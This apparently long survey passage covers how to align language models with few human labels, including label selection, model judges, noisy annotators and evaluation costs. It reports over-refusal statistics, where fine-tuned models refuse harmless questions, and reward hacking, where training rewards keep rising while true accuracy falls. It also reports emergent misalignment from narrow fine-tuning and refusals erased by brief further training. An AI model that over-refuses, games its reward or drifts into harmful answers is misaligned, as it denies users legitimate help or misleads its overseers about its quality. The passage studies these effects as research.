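Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (161,000 comparisons of assistant answers) and the TL;DR dataset (93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts). On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%.

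Those percentages correspond to about 9,700 and 6,500 human labels, which would cost $12,600 and $8,500 at $1.30 each. The first round of a separate test, with the weaker GPT-4o mini as judge, used a number of human labels closer to what a small project could afford. About 1,600 labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 79.9%, and about 900 raised it on TL;DR from 74.7% to 78.1%.

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each DPO-trained model's answers to those of the same model trained with SFT only.

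| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with some random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling, but with 4,000 test prompts, chance could produce gaps of about 2 points. On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of the human ones, so people had little to correct.

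RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. But the random baseline did not repeat the human labels or drop doubtful model labels, so this was not a fair test of the selection rule. When Xu and colleagues removed both features from RLTHF, five rounds of targeted labels brought accuracy on HH-RLHF to only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% for the same procedure with no human labels. Choosing the right pairs was therefore not enough by itself. Repeating human labels and filtering model labels might have made random labels much more useful too, but the team did not test this.

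### Where RLTHF's human labels came from

When the method required a human label, the researchers looked it up in the public dataset instead of collecting a new one. Before the experiments, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR). They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments.

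Their reason was that both datasets contain many careless labels. The altered labels did work better. On HH-RLHF, DPO had a win rate of 55.7% with the altered labels and 51.0% with the originals. But the experiment needed all 161,000 human labels to produce the 9,700 included in its count. A project that hired people to label only 9,700 comparisons could not clean them this way.

The alteration probably also raised the reported accuracy, because labels changed to agree with one reward model are easier for another to predict. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. An accuracy of 89.6% would be very hard to reach on labels that noisy.

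### Seeding a labeller with 500 comparisons

Galatolo and Beloucif use human labels to train a labeller instead of correcting one. They run both answers in each of 500 labelled comparisons through a language model and record its internal activations at the last token, h, from layers just past the middle. They then train a probe to estimate the chance that an answer is a preferred one:

f(h) = σ(W · h + b)

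The probe scores both answers in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. The language model then trains on these labels with DPO or a similar method. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU.

On held-out comparisons, the probe agreed with the original labels 58–62% of the time on HH-RLHF, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 75–80% on Nectar, another preference dataset. An ordinary judge, Qwen3-14B, did better on two of the three datasets. Given written criteria and no human labels, it reached 71% on UltraFeedback and 90% on Nectar, but it scored 47% on HH-RLHF, no better than guessing. A project should therefore test an existing judge before training a probe.

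With 500 human labels each, DPO on the probe's 50,000 labels clearly beat DPO on the 500 original labels for two of the five models tested. For the other three, there was no clear difference. Training on the probe's labels gave worse results than training on all 50,000 original labels for every model under DPO, but better results for three of the five models under IPO on HH-RLHF.

Four people compared 250 pairs of answers, about 42 for each row of the table below. The table shows their verdicts next to those of the judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 500 prompts. Verdicts not shown in the table were ties.

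| Model and training method | Rival labels | People: probe better / rival better | Judge: probe better / rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 50,000 originals | 22% / 61% | 24% / 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 50,000 originals | 21% / 65% | 34% / 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 50,000 originals | 76% / 19% | 34% / 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Random | 42% / 28% | 36% / 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Random | 28% / 28% | 39% / 33% |
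| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Random | 53% / 26% | 28% / 54% |

Galatolo and Beloucif write that people and the judge agreed on the direction of all six results, but people and the judge disagree in both IPO rows. The IPO results also look doubtful because, on Nectar and UltraFeedback, the judge preferred models trained with IPO on random labels to those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. Models trained with IPO therefore probably learned little from any labels in these tests, so similar results from the probe's labels and the original labels are weak evidence of the probe's quality.

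The DPO results give a more believable estimate of the saving. On HH-RLHF, 500 labels and a probe did about as well as 1,000 to 2,500 original labels, a label-efficiency ratio of about 2 to 5 instead of 100. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If model labels agree with the originals with probability q, and the disagreements are random, N of them carry about as much information as

N · (2q − 1)²

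original labels. With q at 0.6, 50,000 labels are worth 50,000 × 0.04 = 2,000. The probe's errors are not really random, because a single rule produces all of them, so the close match may be partly luck.

### Correction and seeding at scale

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project combined both uses of human labels on a pool of 40 million public comparisons. Liu and colleagues built the dataset in two stages, and only the first involved people.

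In the first stage, annotators checked a set of "gold" comparisons, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They pulled eight similar comparisons from the unlabelled pool for each gold comparison the reward model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right (three if it gave the correct answer a 70% chance, one if it gave 95%). The language models then labelled these comparisons, with similar gold examples in the prompt. The team repeated this eight times and collected about a million comparisons.

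In the second stage, the team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and used it to filter the rest of the pool. They kept a comparison if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. People who checked samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding curated comparisons raised its scores steadily, and most of the gain came in the second stage, which needed no new human labels.

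A smaller experiment compared ways of curating the same pool. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weak result may be due to the limited ability of the models, which date from the start of the project, so current models could do better.

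Labels also raised the score more when annotators had better tools. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. A project with few labels may therefore do better to spend more time on each one.

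The team also relabelled the gold set in several ways and measured agreement with the gold labels:

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the gold labels used AI tools, which probably favours the combined methods. Still, the result suggests that a small set of well-checked labels can improve many cheaper ones. It is unclear how small that set can be, because people fully checked up to 500,000 comparisons in this project. Liu and colleagues recommend about 100,000 and did not test the method with 1,000 or 2,000.

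### Written principles instead of labels

Developers can also tell the judge model what to prefer. Anthropic popularized this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles. Its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness.

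Principles can convey some preferences with far less human effort than examples. The company with 200 rules, which needed about 1,180 demonstrations to cover every rule once, could instead give a judge the list, though the judge might not apply the rules as the company intended.

In a recent test, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to produce labels from written criteria, with no labelled examples. For summaries, the criteria were whether the text captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, and was concise. Qualities near the top of the list were to be given more weight. DPO on these labels did almost as well as DPO on human labels.

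For HH-RLHF, the criteria were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with no rule for resolving conflicts between them. DPO on human labels did better than SFT, but DPO on model labels based on these criteria did not. The difference in the criteria may explain part of this gap, although the task is also more subjective.

Rewriting the criteria may not help if the judge is too weak. Galatolo and Beloucif gave written criteria to five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and none did better than chance on HH-RLHF. They also tried improving the prompt automatically, which changed the smallest model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A 4-billion-parameter model gained at most 2 points on UltraFeedback and got worse on Nectar.

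### Comparisons made by ordinary users

A service with many users can collect human comparisons without hiring labelers. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers with a prompt to choose the better one. Users know what they wanted, but they may click without reading both answers.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users. The service takes the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. If careful judges prefer A's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

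½ + η · (μ − ½)

Suppose a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses model A with probability μ = 0.74. That user will choose A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random (η = 0) will choose it in about 25. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then estimates each user's level, and the service discards the labels of users with the lowest estimates. Estimating μ takes only a few dozen comparisons by experts.

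In Cai and Li's test with 400 users and 50 comparisons each, training on comparisons from the most attentive 80% of users gave DPO win rates 1 to 6 points higher than training on everyone's. The benefit disappeared when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then choose answer A equally often.

All 400 users were simulated, and a reward model made the choices of the attentive ones. Real users differ in what they want as well as in how carefully they read. The algorithm would treat someone who prefers model B's short answers as careless, and the service would discard the labels that recorded this unusual preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem. The method also requires a popular product, which most small projects don't have.

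### Checking a judge before using it

Before replacing annotators with a model judge, a project can use some of its human labels to check whether the judge is good enough. A simple accuracy score is hard to interpret because people also disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a statistical test for this decision, but the test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement, so a project can use a changing group of crowd workers.

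Their test needs at least three human labels per item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, takes three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label, and recalculates how well the three labels agree. If R is the agreement among people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the judge may lower it by no more than

0.1 · (1 − R)

For example, if R is 0.4, the limit is 0.06, so agreement must stay above 0.34. The judge passes if at least 95% of the samples meet the limit.

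About 100 items with three human labels each are often enough to test whether a model judge can replace human labelers. At $1.30 per label, the 300 labels cost $390, about a fifth of a $2,000 budget. The test is worth the expense because judges often fail it. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best of five prompting methods. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

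The test is meaningful only when annotators agree at least somewhat, and Omar and colleagues recommend an R of at least 0.2. HH-RLHF barely meets this threshold. If two annotators agree on 63% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, R is about (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26. A judge can pass without representing everyone, because the test compares it with a typical annotator. For projects that serve several groups, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately on each group.

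### Is the saving an accounting effect?

One objection to all these methods is that their label counts omit the human labels used to train the judge. GPT-4o could label 161,000 comparisons for Xu and colleagues because OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback. Even delta learning, which needs no labels, relies on answers from models that their developers had already aligned.

The human labels used to train a judge hardly matter to a project deciding how to spend $2,000, since someone else has paid for them. They may also reduce the total number of labels needed across projects. Suppose training a judge took 1.4 million human comparisons, the number Meta collected for Llama 2. If using it saved 151,000 labels in each project the size of the HH-RLHF experiment, ten such projects would save more labels than its training used.

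The objection is much stronger against claims about how much human judgment is needed to align a model. A method that uses "only 6% human labels" also relies on everything the judge had already learned from people, so it doesn't show that anyone could have aligned the first assistants with so few human labels.

A mismatch between the judge's earlier labels and what the new project wants also matters in practice. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyses a project with a few human labels and many model labels. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the judge does. Adding more model labels reduces random error but does not change this bias.

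Suppose people prefer the more cautious of two kinds of answer 55% of the time, and a model judge prefers it 65% of the time. A million model labels would give an estimate of the human rate of almost exactly 65%, which is 10 points too high. The typical error from n human labels is about 50/√n points, so 25 human labels would be about as accurate as the million model labels. If the judge were off by 2 points, matching its accuracy would take about 625 human labels.

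Model judges may poorly represent people whose preferences differ from those in their training data. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset that records participants' locations and ages. Within location and age groups, a pretrained model's average activations differed between preferred and rejected answers. In the aligned version, this difference was much smaller or absent. This suggests that alignment can hide information a judge would need, although the study did not measure how often aligned models mislabel these groups' preferences.

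In a new domain, such as one company's compliance rules or an unusual medical specialty, a model judge has no earlier human labels to draw on. Liu and colleagues found that language models were more reliable than non-expert annotators in mathematics and coding. The human preferences a judge learned from matter little when a calculation or a program can settle the question.

**Low-resource languages.** More than 95% of the Skywork comparisons are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese, so reward models trained on them learn from very few judgments in other languages. Seeding a new labeller may not solve this problem. When Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes to recognize sentiment in African languages, accuracy reached 84% for Mozambican Portuguese but only 58–60% for Amharic. They attribute the lower accuracy to Amharic's different writing system.

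If the judge and the reward model are both biased toward long answers, RLTHF would miss the errors this causes. To catch them, a project has to collect some human labels on randomly chosen comparisons, including ones on which all the models agree.

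## Where small budgets break down

Checking a random sample of labels will catch a judge model's common errors, but it can easily miss a problem that affects one prompt in a thousand. Small training sets can easily miss such rare problems too. With few labels, reward models are also easier to exploit, a handful of annotators have a lot of influence, and later training can remove the behaviour the model learned. There may also be too few labels to show whether the training worked.

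### Rare situations

If a situation occurs in a share q of prompts, the chance that n random examples all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

A small random sample can miss rare situations, just as it can miss rare topics in a training pool. If a situation occurs once in 1,000 prompts, 1,000 random examples have a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 examples. Collecting ten examples of the situation takes 10,000 random examples on average, which costs $13,000 at $1.30 each. A service with a million requests a day would receive about 1,000 such prompts daily.

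Zhou and colleagues deliberately included 13 refusals of harmful requests in LIMA's training set, or 1.3% of the examples. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to fail when the harmful purpose was implicit. With only ten malicious prompts, the true rate of safe answers could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, but even 88% would be poor for a public assistant.

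A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse direct harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 refusals. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. But it also over-refused, answering only about 40% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon.

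Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the wording of the training answers. Most started with a stock apology and then gave a reason. They had a language model rewrite the 256 answers in several ways and trained a new model on each version.

| Training answers | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless questions answered (XSTest-Safe / OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
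| Apology only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Reason only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

When refusals use a stock apology, the model can learn a crude rule of refusing whenever words such as "blow up" appear, whereas a specific reason ties the answer to what the user is asking for. Dropping the apology brought most of the improvement on harmless questions, and naming the requested action added 9 to 12 points. Together, the two changes almost doubled the share of harmless questions the model answered, without new human labels, but it also complied with slightly more harmful requests.

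Training on more refusals can make over-refusal worse. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding safety examples brought diminishing safety gains, while over-refusal kept rising. Small subsets chosen to cover different behaviours and categories of harm worked better. Researchers have not settled on a standard share of safety data. It was 20% in Kim and Kim's mixture and about 10% in *FalseReject* (2025), which combined 1,300 examples designed to reduce over-refusal with 12,000 general ones.

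In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They chose the harmful requests using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features with recognizable meanings, such as biological weapons or copyright. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety data than on ordinary instructions. Their algorithm then repeatedly added the prompt that brought in the most new safety features per word.

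Dividing by length keeps the algorithm from filling the set with long prompts. A 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud ranked 8th because it touched on several risks, while a 212-word request that repeated the same theme ranked 18,773rd.

Researchers compared training sets on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. WildJailbreak is a public dataset that also contains both kinds of request.

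| Training set | Examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of request | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Harmless requests only | 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Random sample of WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |

The mixture mattered, since either half alone gave an unbalanced model. Li and colleagues tested the selection rule separately by using it to choose 1,200 harmful requests from a single pool. Compared with a random draw, the rule lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 20% to 10% on one set of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests in disguise) and from 24% to 17% on another. It had the lowest rate on five of six tests. Broader coverage probably explains the gain, because the chosen requests included 91.7% of the safety features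 identified by a language model, while a random set of the same size included 70.8%.

Language models wrote most of this data, so the result is weak evidence of how many human-written examples a project needs. But a small project can use the same principle without a sparse autoencoder. It could list 50 risky situations and collect 20 examples of each, including harmless requests that resemble them. A rare situation that appears on average once in a random sample of 1,000 would then have 20 examples. This wouldn't help with situations missing from the list, and Li and colleagues concede that their small set may not cover some extreme cases.

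### Reward models trained on few comparisons

A reward model fitted to few comparisons has more errors for a language model to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then optimize a language model against a small reward model and score its answers with the large one, which stood in for the truth.

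The small model's scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

The constant α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how much the reward model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the reward peaks at α²/(4β). If β doubles, the peak reward falls by half, and the model reaches it at a quarter of the KL divergence.

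Training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but training once on four times as many helped a lot. The researchers caution that the threshold may depend on their set-up, because other experiments at OpenAI suggested that larger models need fewer comparisons to pass it.

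A newer study gives a formula for how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and σ is the spread of true rewards among answers. The share p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, and it measures how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

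Suppose p is 1%. With 1,500 comparisons, the logarithm is 3.4 and the gain cannot exceed 2.6σ. With 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7 and the limit is 4.2σ. A project with 200 times as many labels can therefore gain only about 60% more. This is encouraging for small budgets, but the small project also has to stop optimizing sooner, because moving beyond a K of 3.4 cannot raise its limit and gives the language model more room to exploit errors. In best-of-n sampling, a K of 3.4 corresponds to choosing among about 80 answers, compared with about 16,000 for the larger project.

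Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and found that the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The curve is smooth, with no sign of a sudden threshold at 2,000. However, they collected 300 comparisons on each prompt, so their smallest set covered only two prompts. They also found the best stopping point using the true rewards, which are unavailable in a real project.

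The stopping problem also affects training that uses a fixed judge model and no human labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The trained model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. The team point out that without known answers, a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

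One remedy is to train the model to criticize solutions as well as write them, so that the judge sees an argument against each solution. This raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and maintained it for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every time by writing at length. The method needs no extra labels, but the evidence comes only from mathematics.

Using DPO instead of a reward model does not avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO shows a similar decline when training moves the model too far, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. With either method, a project should hold out some human comparisons for evaluating checkpoints. New labels on the model's current answers can also correct errors that training has begun to exploit.

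### Careless annotators and divided ones

Some labels are wrong because the annotator was tired or careless. Others accurately record what one person wants, but most users want something else. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates above 20% in many preference datasets and notes that a preference often has no true label to check against.

Random errors are expensive when labels are scarce. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider labels that are reversed at random with probability ε. They prove that a corrected version of DPO falls short of the best possible model by at most about

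constant · 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d is the number of parameters to learn. The bound shrinks only with the square root of n, so making up for the errors takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This is the same discount as in the rough estimate of what a probe's 50,000 labels are worth.

| Labels reversed | Labels needed for the same guarantee | Clean labels that 1,500 noisy ones are worth |
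|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 times | 1,500 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 960 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 540 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 240 |
| 40% | 25 times | 60 |

The corrected loss subtracts the effect that reversed labels have on average. If L is the DPO loss for the label as given and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, it is

[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true label has a loss of 0.31, the opposite label has a loss of 1.31, and the probability ε that a label is reversed is 0.2. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is reversed. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.31, the loss for the true label. The correction removes the bias but cannot restore the lost information, and the developer has to know or estimate ε.

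A related correction helped in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which reversed 40% of the labels in an HH-RLHF experiment. GPT-5 preferred the DPO-trained model's answers over the SFT model's in 62% of comparisons, and those of the model trained with the correction in 71%. Three human judges preferred them in 62.6% and 67.6% of comparisons, but they judged only 100 prompts, so chance could explain the 5-point difference.

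Other results make noise look less harmful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed close to their noise-free scores on two benchmarks when 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted. This can be consistent with the theory, under which reversing a quarter of the labels leaves a quarter of the information. That may be enough in a large dataset but not in one with 1,500 labels.

Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves. Suppose an annotator reads a share η of the comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. If the annotator sees the same clear-cut pair twice, the chance of giving the same answer both times is

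(1 + η²) / 2

When annotators see the same two-option comparison twice, the expected rate of matching answers is 100% for someone who is always careful, 82% for someone who is careful 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, and 50% for someone who always guesses. This check does not penalize unusual preferences, because it compares each person's answers only with their own. But it rarely gives a clear cut-off for removing annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent annotators were in their judgments of harm and found a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators.

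**Repeated labels.** Having three people label each pair and taking the majority reduces noise, but it uses up a small budget quickly. With 20% errors, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which by the formula above makes it worth 0.63 clean labels. Using the same three labels on three different pairs is worth 1.08. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for evaluation, that under certain assumptions a large enough budget is better used to label more items than to relabel the same ones.

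Three labels are also too few to show whether people really disagree. If each annotator errs at random 20% of the time, three annotators will split two to one on 48% of the pairs on which everyone has the same preference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a split among its three annotators could mean either a difference in values or one person's misreading. It also suggests that reward models, like majority votes, may wrongly present contested judgments as fact.

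More annotators per item can help where opinions really differ. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicted from the text alone how much people would disagree, with moderate success. It suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. The predictions were least reliable for items with strongly opposed opinions, where extra annotators matter most.

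**Who does the labelling.** If a group makes up 10% of users, a random panel of five annotators has a 59% chance of including none of its members. A project with 1,500 comparisons might employ only slightly more than five annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each. At that rate, 1,500 comparisons would take 22 people. A random panel of that size would include about two members of the group on average, and would include none 10% of the time.

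*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that annotators' demographics and how developers handle disagreement both affect the trained model's behaviour. It warns that even data from a diverse panel can produce a model with a single viewpoint if training reduces every disagreement to one preferred answer. Annotators can disagree substantially even on simple questions. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), 80 people judged whether 50 questions called for a subjective answer, and their agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

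*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends treating annotation like a survey, choosing annotators to reflect the people who will use the model and keeping each person's labels separate. A small project could ask 150 people for ten comparisons each instead of 22 people for 67. This produces about the same number of labels but costs more in recruiting and instructions. Keeping the labels separate lets the project check later whether the model serves one group worse than another, though 15 people from a group can reveal only large differences.

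Savings measured with a single simulated annotator may also disappear when annotators have different preferences. In the robot experiment, active selection stopped helping once the labels came from a crowd. Recording how long annotators take provides more information with little extra effort. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to match ordinary training with 61–83% of the comparisons, but they found no such benefit with real annotators.

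### What few examples teach, few can undo

A small training set can change a model's behaviour because the necessary change is often small, but later training can reverse it just as easily. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues, but little in its training leads it to stop once it has begun to comply. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples changes these first tokens most, which helps explain why a few training steps can remove refusals.

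Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can also weaken its safety training by accident. This might happen when a company fine-tunes an open model on 1,000 customer-service answers, none of which contains a refusal. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding a small number of safety examples to the new training data can largely offset this kind of loss, probably because fine-tuning changes the model's behavior without erasing what it learned about harm. A project that fine-tunes an aligned model should therefore include some refusals in its data, even if its task doesn't require them.

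*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects an aligned model's refusals during later fine-tuning by constraining its predictions. It compares the model with its base version on harmful questions, finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's confidence in them. The method cannot add safe behaviour that the original training did not teach.

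Narrow fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one area, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 49 fine-tuning datasets from research on this and related effects, including 41 that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment. Its main experiments used 13 datasets with at least 4,000 examples each, so that too little data would be an unlikely explanation for a weak effect. Twelve had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers, which helps separate the effect of the bad answers from that of training on the subject.

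These datasets are larger than many small projects could afford, so they do not show that a few dozen bad examples would have the same effect. But 4,000 examples is tiny compared with the data used for a model's original alignment. A project that buys or generates several thousand demonstrations in one field could train a systematic fault into its model without noticing, especially if it tests the model only in that field.

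The damage is uneven and depends on the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some test questions revealed much more misalignment than others after the same narrow training. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activations before that training. A short set of test questions may therefore miss the misalignment.

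It is also uncertain how easily a model recovers from emergent misalignment. Earlier studies reported that brief training on good examples could reverse it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They reproduced the misalignment, but most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Both the misalignment and the recovery depended heavily on surface features of the training data. A project that tries to repair a model with a few good examples should check that the content of the model's answers has improved, not just their length and style.

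Fine-tuning on even a well-designed small dataset can weaken a model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 2,400 safety examples, its score fell by 1.6 points on the knowledge test MMLU and by 1.8 points on school mathematics, but rose slightly on a set of science questions. Running the same general tests before and after fine-tuning would reveal such losses, and this requires no new human labels if the questions have known answers.

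### The cost of measuring a gain

A project also needs labels to find out whether its method worked. Suppose people compare answers from a new model with answers from an old one, and the new model's true win rate is p. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the project needs

n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. The divisor is the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the cost.

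| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | $60 |
| 60% | 190 | $250 |
| 55% | 780 | $1,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,400 |

Detecting a win rate of 55% would use half of a $2,000 budget, and detecting one of 52% would cost more than three times the whole budget. Ties raise these costs because only comparisons with a winner count. If annotators call a quarter of the pairs a tie, as they did in some of LIMA's comparisons, getting the 780 decisive judgments needed to detect a 55% win rate takes about 1,040 comparisons. Even without ties, a comparison on LIMA's 300 test prompts could reliably detect only a win rate of about 58% or more.

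The number of human judgments a project needs also depends on how it compares models. To compare a selection rule with a random baseline, many researchers measure each trained model's win rate against a third model. Detecting a difference of 5 points this way takes about 1,560 independent judgments for each model, or 3,100 in total. Comparing the two trained models' answers directly takes about 780. The direct comparison is usually better for a small project, although its result is hard to relate to those in other papers. It also tests only two particular models, and another training run with the same method might give a different result.

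These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments are not. Someone who likes short answers will favour the model that writes them again and again. The standard correction multiplies the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgments resemble each other, beyond the general agreement among people. With a ρ of just 0.02, 780 judgments become about 920 if each person makes 10, but about 2,000 if each makes 78.

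An evaluation that treats repeated ratings by one person as ratings by different people can report a significant improvement too easily. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated one model that matched human raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then checked how many ratings it took to tell them apart. On social media comments that groups of people had rated in batches of 20, a test that ignored the batches needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy, while a test that accounted for them needed 2,500.

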